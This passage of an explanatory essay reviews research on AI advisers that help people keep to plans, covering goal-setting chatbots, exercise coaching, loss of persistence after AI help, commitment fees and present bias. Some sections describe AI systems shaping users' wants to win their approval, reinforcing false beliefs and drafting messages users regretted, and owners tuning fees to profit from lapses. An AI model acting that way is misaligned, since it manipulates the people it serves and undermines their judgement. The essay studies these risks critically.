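Guidance helped a good deal without any LLM, and feedback helped considerably more. Adding suggestions to guidance made no difference. Part of the gain from feedback comes from the study's design, because the feedback bot required people to supply details such as a date and a measurable result before moving on, and the coders gave points for those same details.

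Commitment didn't rise with any of the bots, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it fell. The averages for the control and full bots differ by 0.26 points, which would normally be statistically significant in groups of about 110 people, but in a separate analysis of commitment the effect is smaller and not significant. The intention to act was significantly lower with the full bot than with the control bot. That result is from a single question in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

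Schimpf and colleagues expected commitment to rise because an LLM can feel more like a human companion. People did report more human contact with the full bot, and those who felt more of it were more committed, but something else about the bot cancelled out the benefit. Spelling out a goal may have made people notice how much effort it would take. The goal may also have felt less like their own after the bot had questioned and corrected it several times. Schimpf and colleagues cite other research in which "optimal" goals written by an AI undermined motivation when people felt that the AI had imposed them.

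They also point out that lower commitment may be more realistic. If the bot's questions make Cara notice she has underestimated a report again, she is right to give up the plan. But Ana already knows her report takes 8 units of effort, so she has nothing to gain from losing enthusiasm. If she comes to see the report as the bot's project and values it at 9 instead of 10, working tonight is worth 0.7 × 9 − 8 = −1.7 to her, and she needs a bigger push than before.

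The experiment can't show which of these happened, because it lasted 10 to 15 minutes and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether people acted. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should help people choose a suitable goal before refining it, have them think about obstacles before they commit, and leave them some flexibility. They didn't test these changes. They ran the study in December 2024 with GPT-4o, so a newer model might ask its questions more tactfully.

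Some earlier work did look at whether people reached their goals. Schimpf and colleagues describe a study by Terblanche and co-authors in which people with a chatbot did about as well as people with a human coach, and both groups did better than people who received only information. But in another study, on adopting new technology, LLM chatbots were no better than scripted ones at helping people set goals. Much of the benefit may come from having someone or something take people through the steps.

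### Coaching people to exercise

It is easy to check whether people keep to an exercise plan, because a phone or watch can record what they do. Researchers tried using chatbots to help people exercise long before LLMs. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) cites a review of chatbots for exercise, diet and sleep that found small to moderate effects, which varied widely and often didn't last. Another review found repetitive content and little long-term follow-up.

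An LLM could at least vary what it writes and respond to what someone tells it about their week. The same paper reports a test of this with one runner preparing for a half marathon. A single case can reveal practical problems, but it can't show whether the LLM helped, because nobody knows how the runner would have trained without it.

*Bloom* (2025) used a better comparison. It tested an exercise app that combines an LLM coach with goal setting, planning, activity tracking and notifications. The four-week field study randomly assigned 54 people to use either the full app or a version without the LLM. This design tests what an LLM adds to an ordinary exercise app, which is what anyone deciding whether to build an LLM coach needs to know.

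But 54 people are too few to answer it reliably. If the groups were equal in size and the LLM raised activity by half a standard deviation (usually called a medium effect), a trial this small would produce a statistically significant result less than half the time. It could easily miss effects like those in the earlier review, and four weeks is too short to see whether an effect lasts. Bloom's designers mainly wanted to learn how to build such apps, and a small study is more useful for that.

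*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, a review of medical research, describes a still smaller trial, a 2025 pilot by Oh and co-authors with 36 patients. According to the review, constant engagement with a chatbot led to more physical activity than in the control group. If the comparison picked out patients who kept using the chatbot, those patients may already have been keener to exercise, just as the smokers who signed commitment contracts were already keener to quit.

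Knowing which part of the coaching matters would also help. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes research designed to isolate the effect of a coaching chatbot's empathy over a longer period. This is relevant to Schimpf and colleagues' finding that a sense of human contact was associated with greater commitment but didn't raise it overall.

### Choosing when to interrupt

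A coach that waits for Ana to open an app is little use at nine in the evening, when she has just closed her report. Some tools step in unprompted. Schimpf and colleagues mention an early one called MyTime, which combined goals, a record of phone use and reminders about time limits. Users named the apps they considered a waste of time, so MyTime could aim to reduce their use of those apps without any guesswork about what they wanted on reflection.

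Newer tools are designed to predict when a prompt will help. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of an exercise assistant that uses machine learning and "just-in-time" prompts. Publishing the plan before the results makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, but it does not show that the prompts work.

A trial like this has to separate the effect of the prompts' timing from the effect of their number. Suppose Ana goes for a walk after one in five prompts that arrive at random times and two in five that arrive at good moments. Ten random prompts and five well-timed ones would each lead to two walks, but the random ones would interrupt her twice as often. Comparing each set with no prompts would show the same two extra walks and miss this difference. It would be better to compare well-timed prompts with the same number sent at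 random times.

General assistants are acquiring similar features. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced Reflect, which gives users a summary of how they have been using Claude, along with quiet hours and reminders to take a break (MacRumors, *Anthropic Adds 'Reflect' Feature to Claude for Tracking Your Usage*, 2026). Reflect also asks users questions, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Ana may regularly ask Claude to write things that she would rather learn to write, and an adviser could learn this from her answer but not from her requests.

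In October, according to MacRumors, Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, an agent that contacts people unprompted to suggest things that need their attention. In November, Anthropic let people connect their bank accounts to Claude so that it can track their spending and upcoming bills. Claude can't move money, so it could warn someone who was about to break a savings plan but couldn't lock the money away. The product announcements contain no evidence about whether anyone saves more or gets to bed earlier.

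### Help that makes the next task harder

Ordinary assistants can also work against people's long-term aims by doing too much for them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three short experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group had no AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 each fraction problem and its solution in advance, so people could get a correct answer just by asking. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone.

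| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People did better while they had the AI but worse after they lost it. The later fall in correct answers was statistically significant in all three experiments. The rise in skipped problems was significant in the first and third, but the difference in the second could be due to chance.

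The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. This removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone had the AI, and exclusions were about equal. The gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

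How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. Asking for hints may do less damage, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, well above the control group's 77 per cent, although neither group had help. The groups must have differed in some other way, even though their scores on the initial test were similar.

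Skipping a fraction problem differs somewhat from Ana's lapse. Participants had made no plan to finish, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so giving up may have been sensible. But the control group had the same reason to give up and did so less often.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder than before. People also miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. Suppose that after a few weeks of having the AI write her reports, Ana's 8 units of effort feel like 9. Working tonight is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 9 = −2, so the penalty needed to get her to work rises from more than 1 unit to more than 2. Asking the AI to write the report becomes even more attractive, and each time she does, the next report may feel harder.

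Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI, so the experiments can't show whether that happens over weeks. Studies in education suggest the harm can last longer. Liu and colleagues cite two trials from 2025. In one, by Bastani and co-authors, high school students practised maths with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In the other, by Barcaui, undergraduates showed lasting losses after doing coursework with AI.

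An adviser could give hints instead of answers to people who want to learn. Liu and colleagues doubt that this kind of fix will be enough, because people will still be tempted to hand over the work. Even if Ana chooses a hints-only setting on Sunday, she can ask another chatbot for the whole report on Tuesday. If she only needs to send a client something and doesn't care about learning the skill, handing over the work may not be a problem.

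### Choices that add up

Some downsides of using AI may be hard to notice in any single decision. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of them (84.4 per cent) named productivity as their most frequent use of AI.

Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI (−0.16). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, some described asking people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

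Participants knew whether they had given up AI for the two weeks, which could have influenced how they behaved or answered. The trial also doesn't show that giving up AI left people better off overall, since they lost its help with their work. But it does suggest a downside that an adviser would miss if it checked one decision at a time. Each time Ana asks an AI instead of a colleague, she may be making a reasonable choice that she would stand by the next day. But when she looks back over a month, she might wish she had talked to more people.

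### Using AI on purpose

How long people use an AI may matter less for their well-being than whether they mean to use it. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined this among users of the company's own product. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and confidence in their abilities.

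People who said they used AI intentionally and felt in control of it generally scored higher on all four. The time they spent with Claude was almost unrelated to their scores. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the strongest correlation was 0.36, between intentional use and self-knowledge. At that strength, intentional use would account for about 13 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge scores.

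These are correlations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell which factor causes the other. Using AI deliberately might help people know themselves better, or people who already know themselves well might use it more deliberately. Both scores come from people's own answers, so someone who likes to think of themselves as thoughtful could score well on both.

Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language article on the study, lists further problems. The participants were paid volunteers, with heavy users and paying subscribers overrepresented, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and nobody outside the company, which sells Claude, reviewed the study. Only 28 per cent of participants completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some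 of those who dropped out had cut down because Claude was harming them, the second survey would have missed them.

Respondents also used the idea of a deliberate choice loosely. According to Diario TI, 86 per cent described their use of AI as a deliberate decision and 38 per cent admitted turning to it out of habit at times, so at least 24 per cent must have said both. Even someone who always uses AI deliberately may not be keeping to their plans. Ana, for example, could consciously decide every Tuesday night to have Claude write the coursework she had meant to write herself.

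Of the four scores, only people's confidence in their own capabilities changed significantly over the six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. This could mean that the effect Liu and colleagues found builds up over time, but Anews reports that changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the decline. Young people may also lose confidence when they move from university to work. Anthropic is preparing a study of young adults, including some who don't use Claude, which should help separate these explanations.

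### Testing the whole idea

None of these studies tested an adviser that learns what a person wants now and what they want on reflection, acts on both, and then finds out whether the person stands by the result. Schimpf and colleagues recorded people's goals but not what those people did next. Liu and colleagues measured what people did, but only on problems the researchers chose.

A trial of such an adviser would need to measure more than whether people finish what they planned. Suppose Ana plans to work on a report on each of 100 evenings, but on 30 of them the client has postponed the project. Finishing leaves her 3 units worse off on those 30 evenings and 2 units better off on the other 70. The table compares three ways of treating her, assuming that she answers the adviser honestly.

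| What the adviser does | Reports finished | Evenings she would stand by | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Locks the television every evening | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Asks first, and locks it only if the client hasn't postponed | 70 | 100 | 140 |

In a trial that counted finished reports, the lock on every evening would score higher, although Ana would be much better off with the adviser that asks. To learn this, researchers would have to ask her about individual evenings, including those when the adviser let her stop. Someone other than the adviser should ask the questions, since the adviser could influence her answers. It would be sensible to ask her again some weeks later, and to ask the same questions of people who had only an ordinary reminder.

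Diario TI reports that Anthropic is testing a feature that lets people specify how they want Claude to interact with them and has Claude remember it. Anthropic wants to see whether this leads to more intentional use. The feature could supply part of what a self-control adviser needs. If Ana used it to ask for hints instead of finished coursework, Claude would have a record of what she wanted in a calm moment. If she later asked for the whole report and Claude gave her only hints, researchers could check the next day whether she was glad it had.

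## When would such a system override choices the person would stand by?

The simplest case is when the adviser mistakes a good reason for a lapse. Suppose Ana's young son is ill on some evenings, and writing the report would then take her 15 units of effort instead of 8. By the long-run criterion, writing is worth 10 − 15 = −5 on those evenings, so she is right to skip it, but the adviser can observe only that the report is unfinished.

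Suppose Ana has agreed to pay a penalty for each night she skips. The table shows what she would do under penalties of different sizes, and her average gain by the long-run criterion if her son is ill one night in ten.

| Her beta | Penalty | Ordinary night | Emergency | Average gain per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | skips | skips | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | writes | skips and pays | 1.65 |
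| 0.7 | 12 | writes | writes | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | skips and pays | skips and pays | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | writes | skips and pays | 1.49 |

A penalty of 12 binds her strictly. In an emergency, writing feels like 0.7 × 10 − 15 = −8, which is better than losing 12, so she writes and ends up 5 units worse off. If emergencies happen with probability p, strict binding is worth 2(1 − p) − 5p on average. If p is above about 0.29, she would do better with no adviser.

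If the penalty for not writing is 1.5, Ana will write on an ordinary night, because writing, at −1, is better for her than paying. In an emergency she will pay and look after her son. The arrangement is worth 2(1 − p) − 1.5p, where p is the chance of an emergency, so it is better than nothing until p reaches about 0.57. Any penalty between 1 and 8 would lead to the same choices, but with a lower one she loses less when her son is ill.

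That range of fees depends on her beta. If it is really 0.5, writing on an ordinary night feels worth 5 − 8 = −3 to her, so she skips it and pays the 1.5 fee every time. She ends up worse off than without the adviser, like the savers in John's trial who chose penalties that were too weak. She needs a fee above 3. A fee of 3.1 would also work if her beta were 0.7, and would cost her only a little more as long as emergencies are rare.

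### Leaving room for reasons the adviser can't check

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied the same problem for saving. People want to keep their options open because they expect to learn more about their needs later, but they also want to limit those options because they expect to be tempted. Amador and colleagues compare setting these limits to the problem an employer faces with an employee who knows more than the employer does. The earlier self sets the limits, and the later self knows the circumstances but may not report them honestly. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving.

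Suppose Ana earns £3,000 a month. Without present bias, she would save £1,500 in an ordinary month and £1,000 in the most expensive month she can foresee. With present bias (a beta of 0.7), she saves about £1,240 and £780. (These figures assume logarithmic utility, with spending counting double in the expensive month.) A £1,000 minimum doesn't change what she saves in an ordinary month, but it raises her saving in the most expensive month to what she would choose without the bias. No need she can foresee would justify saving less, so the minimum can only help. She also has no reason to invent an emergency, because the minimum applies whether or not she has one.

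An adviser could use the same approach for work that Ana can do in small amounts, such as twenty minutes on a thesis each weekday. But the minimum may be too high if something happens that is worse than anything she planned for. If her boiler and her car both fail in the same month, she may be unable to save even £1,000. The working-paper version by Amador and colleagues also applies the analysis to a "paternalistic" planner, such as a government that sets a minimum amount of schooling. An adviser that chose Ana's minimum for her would likewise be a paternalistic planner, and would need information as good as hers about how bad her worst month could be.

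A minimum is less useful for a report that Ana either finishes or doesn't. An exit fee may be worth having in that case, even if the money benefits nobody, which economists call money-burning. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected the original paper on this point and showed that money-burning can be part of the best arrangement when there are two possible situations. For Ana, these are an ordinary night and an emergency. She pays the fee only in an emergency, when she has done nothing wrong, because the prospect of paying it keeps her at her desk on ordinary nights.

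### Plans that outlive their reasons

A child's illness may last several days. Halac and Yared studied lasting changes of this kind in a model of a government that is tempted to overspend, where a shock in one period affects what is likely in the next. Budget rules can't cover every contingency, so it may be best to leave the government some discretion.

If an emergency tonight makes another one tomorrow 70 per cent likely, even the exit fee would leave Ana worse off on average tomorrow (2 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.7 = −0.45). The adviser should therefore suspend her plan for a few days after an emergency.

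Suspending the plan can discourage false claims, even though it seems to invite them. Tonight Ana values an evening off at 1 unit and having tomorrow's report written at 1.4. If she knows she would skip the report without the plan, she expects a false claim to gain her 1 unit and lose her 1.4. If she is naive, she expects to write the report anyway, so the suspension doesn't deter her.

Other changes are permanent. Suppose that each week there is a 2 per cent chance that Ana's career changes so that reports are worth only 6 to her from then on. Enforcing the plan gains her 2 units per report before the change and loses her 2 per report after it. After about 34 weeks, the change is more likely than not to have happened, so the plan should end by then unless she renews it.

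Strict binding also hides evidence that a plan is out of date. With a penalty of 12, Ana keeps writing reports she no longer values, and her record looks perfect. If the fee were 1.5 instead, she would start paying it every time, which would at least give the adviser a reason to ask what has changed.

### The model's own patience

An adviser built on a language model may apply the model's time preferences in place of the person's. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between earlier and later payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question they would first choose the later payment. The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 for the least patient answer to 0.95 for the most patient.

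When the models were told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted by close to the full 0.33. Several others, including GPT-4o, gave less patient answers when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and others answered almost at random. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also gave less patient answers when told to imagine living through a disaster and more patient answers when told they were a finance minister.

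An adviser could do harm by using a discount factor that is too high or too low for the person. A steadily impatient person never planned to write the report and would stand by skipping it. An adviser that used a discount factor of 0.95 would value the report at 0.95 × 10 − 8 = 1.5 and press this person to write it. One that used 0.62 would value it at −1.8 and help Ana skip hers. The experiment used delays of weeks, not a day, so these figures are only an illustration. Sunstein points out that AI need not be present-biased, but an adviser without that bias could still be too patient for the person it advises.

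The experiment is some way from real advice, since the models date from 2024 and 2025, the stakes were a few imaginary cents, and each model was choosing for itself or for a character it had been told to play. A developer could avoid much of the problem by giving the model the person's own valuations and checking whether irrelevant details change its advice. If Ana mentions that her day was a disaster, the adviser should ask whether she is too tired to work, but the word "disaster" alone shouldn't make it give less weight to tomorrow.

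### An owner who profits from lapses

An adviser may know exactly how present-biased someone is and use that knowledge to benefit its owner. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) shows how a seller could do this. In its example, scaled up to pounds, a customer has £81 of income to spread over three months. The customer has a beta of one half, meaning that present bias halves the weight they give to later months, and doesn't know it.

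The customer's favourite simple plan would pay £54 in the first month and £13.50 in each of the next two. A seller instead offers £24 in the first month and a choice in the second. The customer can then take nothing and receive £150 in the third month, or take £24 and receive £7 in the third. They expect to wait for the £150, so the offer looks as good as the simple plan. When the second month comes, they take the £24. The seller could never afford to pay everyone £150, but it can make the offer because nobody waits for the money. The customer receives £55 in total, and the seller keeps £26.

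Competition and longer contracts can remove most of the harm. Sellers who compete have to return their profit to customers through better terms. Each month, a customer on a longer contract expects to choose the frugal option but chooses the easier one, which postpones the cut in spending by another month. Spending stays smooth until the last month, which matters less the longer the contract runs, so the loss from present bias shrinks towards zero when judged by the customer's long-run preferences.

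This reassuring result has exceptions that could easily apply to AI advisers. The loss doesn't vanish if sellers don't know the customer's present bias, or if customers can sign with several sellers at once, as people do with credit cards. It also doesn't vanish when the contract is about effort, as with Ana's reports. The seller then offers a plan with all the work due almost immediately, and the customer keeps putting some of it off.

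An adviser that measured present bias would remove the first obstacle, but customers might not benefit. Gottlieb and Zhang find that when the seller has the bargaining power, long contracts are still efficient but leave customers worse off, by the long-run criterion, than if they had never signed.

Exit fees give the owner a similar opportunity, because an owner who kept the fees would earn most by setting them just too low to work. If Ana's beta is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.7, she expects any fee above 1 to keep her at her desk. A fee of 3.1 would keep her there, so it would earn the owner nothing on ordinary nights. She expects a fee of 2.9 to work just as well, but she would pay it every time.

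The best reply, given by Sunstein (2013) in *The Storrs Lectures*, is that markets often punish companies for exploiting people's mistakes and offer many products that help with self-control. But he says competition can also reward exploitation, because companies that refuse to exploit mistakes lose business to companies that do. His examples are mortgages, credit cards and mobile phones.

### Approval that the adviser helped to produce

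Ben skips his reports because they take 11 units of effort and bring 10 of benefit. Suppose an adviser wrongly estimates that they are worth 13 to him and tells him so whenever one is due. If his own valuation moves a fifth of the way towards the adviser's each month, it reaches 10.6 after one month and about 11.1 after two. He then thinks the reports are worth writing and says he is glad of the push. As in Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can earn someone's approval by changing what they want. Ben would say the same thing if he had discovered that the reports were more useful than he thought.

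Teachers and friends change people's tastes too, and someone who wants to learn to enjoy exercise may welcome such influence, so forbidding all of it would be a mistake. It would be more useful to ask whether Ben agreed to the influence beforehand, and whether his new view lasts once the adviser stops repeating its own.

A large study of real conversations gives some idea of how people rate this kind of influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that:

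- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentically their own;
- their actions don't fit their values.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations from none to severe. For actions, severe meant the user was handing over many decisions in different areas of life. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. The ratings in the table come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

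| What the AI might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval when there was potential | Approval when there were signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | above average | below average |

The ratings in the last two columns cover both moderate and severe cases. Severe cases are rare, but at the rate for beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some areas, at about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

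In about 50 cases, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. Some said the message "wasn't me". But users who had apparently acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them and rated the conversations well, so later ratings don't reliably reveal the harm.

The fall in approval is also weaker evidence that people changed their minds than it seems. The researchers compared ratings of different conversations, since nobody rated the same one twice. They often identified the harmful conversations by the user's regret, so low ratings for those are unsurprising. They could also have missed people who regretted something later but never told Claude. The study covers only Claude and used another Anthropic model as the judge.

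By Anthropic's account, these users asked Claude what to do and it told them, so they weren't passively manipulated. Most were therefore not having their choices overridden, but an adviser that agrees to decide for Ana whenever she asks can produce the same result as overriding her choices. If its developer trains it on ratings given the same evening, those ratings may reward it for doing so. The usual kind of training may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts, designed to elicit disempowering replies, to test a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

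### Can good advice weaken someone's judgement?

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that a choice engine can correct people's mistakes while respecting their autonomy and dignity. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that choice engines would be most dangerous if they worked well. One traditional argument for leaving people free to choose is that they know their own circumstances best. An AI may come to know some of those circumstances better than they do, but Sunstein would still leave every option open.

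Cosmos Institute replies that making choices also trains people to choose, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought. Someone who accepts the engine's choice of car may get a better car, but hasn't had to work out what matters to her. After ten years of such decisions she could still opt out, but she might no longer have the judgement to do it well. She would also find it harder to notice if the engine began to serve somebody else's interests.

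The second objection is that somebody has to decide which of a person's wishes count as biases. If the engine decides, people may gradually adopt its model of them and see this as self-improvement. Ben's growing enthusiasm for reports is a small example.

The evidence for the first objection is indirect. Cosmos Institute cites the trial by Bastani and co-authors, in which students who had practised with ChatGPT did 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. That fits the persistence trials by Liu and colleagues. But the people in these studies lost practice at solving problems that have answers. The studies didn't test whether years of good recommendations would make someone worse at deciding how to live.

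In his 2013 lectures, Sunstein listed reduced learning among the strongest objections to paternalism, along with the risk that officials make the same errors as everyone else. He answered that such objections are too abstract until someone shows that they hold in a particular case. Sharma and colleagues offer a way to sort the cases. In their view, people are disempowered when they lose a skill they need for judging what matters, but not when they have GPS and lose the ability to navigate by the stars. By that standard, Ana can safely let the adviser remember her deadlines, but she risks more if she stops asking herself which reports deserve an evening.

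Personalisation is the strongest part of Sunstein's defence. He describes evidence that calorie labels have less effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them. He also describes evidence that the average person in one large sample would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A personal adviser could leave alone the people who don't need help, but it would have to learn a lot about everyone's weaknesses to identify those people.

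The word "paternalism" fits some advisers better than others. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides the debate into people who support mandates and bans, people who support only measures that leave others free to choose, and people who oppose paternalism altogether. None of these positions neatly covers a penalty that Ana sets for herself, because nobody else is deciding what is good for her. If the adviser sets the penalty or prevents her from leaving, the adviser is making that decision.

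### Building in a way out

Ana needs to be able to leave an arrangement on the night and to change its rules for the future, and these call for different safeguards. Rule changes should take effect the next day, as they did with Allcott and colleagues' phone limits. But if leaving also took until the next day, she couldn't get out in an emergency, so a penalty for leaving that night is better than a long delay.

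Even a small fee is a poor way to treat someone in serious trouble. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and argue that immediate safety should come first in those cases. If Ana had a few free exits each month, she would probably use them up before an emergency. Using one tonight gains her 1 unit. Saving it to avoid a fee of 1.5 later is worth at most 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 to her tonight, and less if an emergency isn't certain.

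A refund would work better. Ana could pay the 1.5, record her reason, and get the money back once a friend had accepted the reason. If the friend never made a mistake, emergencies would cost her nothing in the end, and the arrangement would be worth 2(1 − p), which is more than zero however common emergencies were. In practice, she would have to share private matters with the friend, who might be too strict or too easily persuaded.

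Recorded reasons also help when Ana reviews her evenings later. The adviser can compare how often she left with what she thinks on a calm day about having left.

| How often she leaves | What she thinks later | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | she was right to leave | the fee suits her | nothing |
| Often | she wishes she had stayed | the fee is too low for her beta | raise the fee or drop it |
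| Often | she was right to leave | the plan is out of date, or emergencies are common | end or suspend the plan |
| Rarely | she wishes she had left more often | the fee is too high, or the plan is out of date | lower the fee or end the plan |

An adviser that reviewed only the evenings when Ana left would miss the last row, so it also has to ask about the evenings when she stayed.

Later review doesn't protect Ben, because by then he agrees with the adviser. He should write down how much he values reports before he starts using the adviser, and keep that first version each time he renews. If his valuation has risen from 10 to 11.1, he can look for a reason that doesn't come from the adviser, such as a client who has given him more work. The steadily impatient person could use the same kind of record to show that they had never planned to write.

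An expiry date is the best protection against an outdated plan, as long as Ana doesn't have to renew on a night when a report is due. On a Sunday, with the first report a few days away, she can judge the plan without having to face the work that night. A naive person may still decline to renew because they think they no longer need help. But nearly all the savers in the Philippines who reached their chosen date locked their money up again, so expiry needn't end arrangements that people value.

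To keep the owner's interests from influencing the fees, the money should go back to Ana or to a charity, and someone with no stake in the product should be able to inspect how the adviser sets the fees. The adviser could still misestimate her beta by accident. Charging a flat subscription instead would remove the owner's reason to set fees too low, but the owner would then earn more the longer she needs the adviser.

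A week without the adviser before each renewal would help with that and give Ana practice deciding for herself. If during that week she writes the reports that matter to her, she may no longer need the penalty. If she skips them all and wishes she hadn't, she has a reason to renew that doesn't depend on the adviser's opinion.
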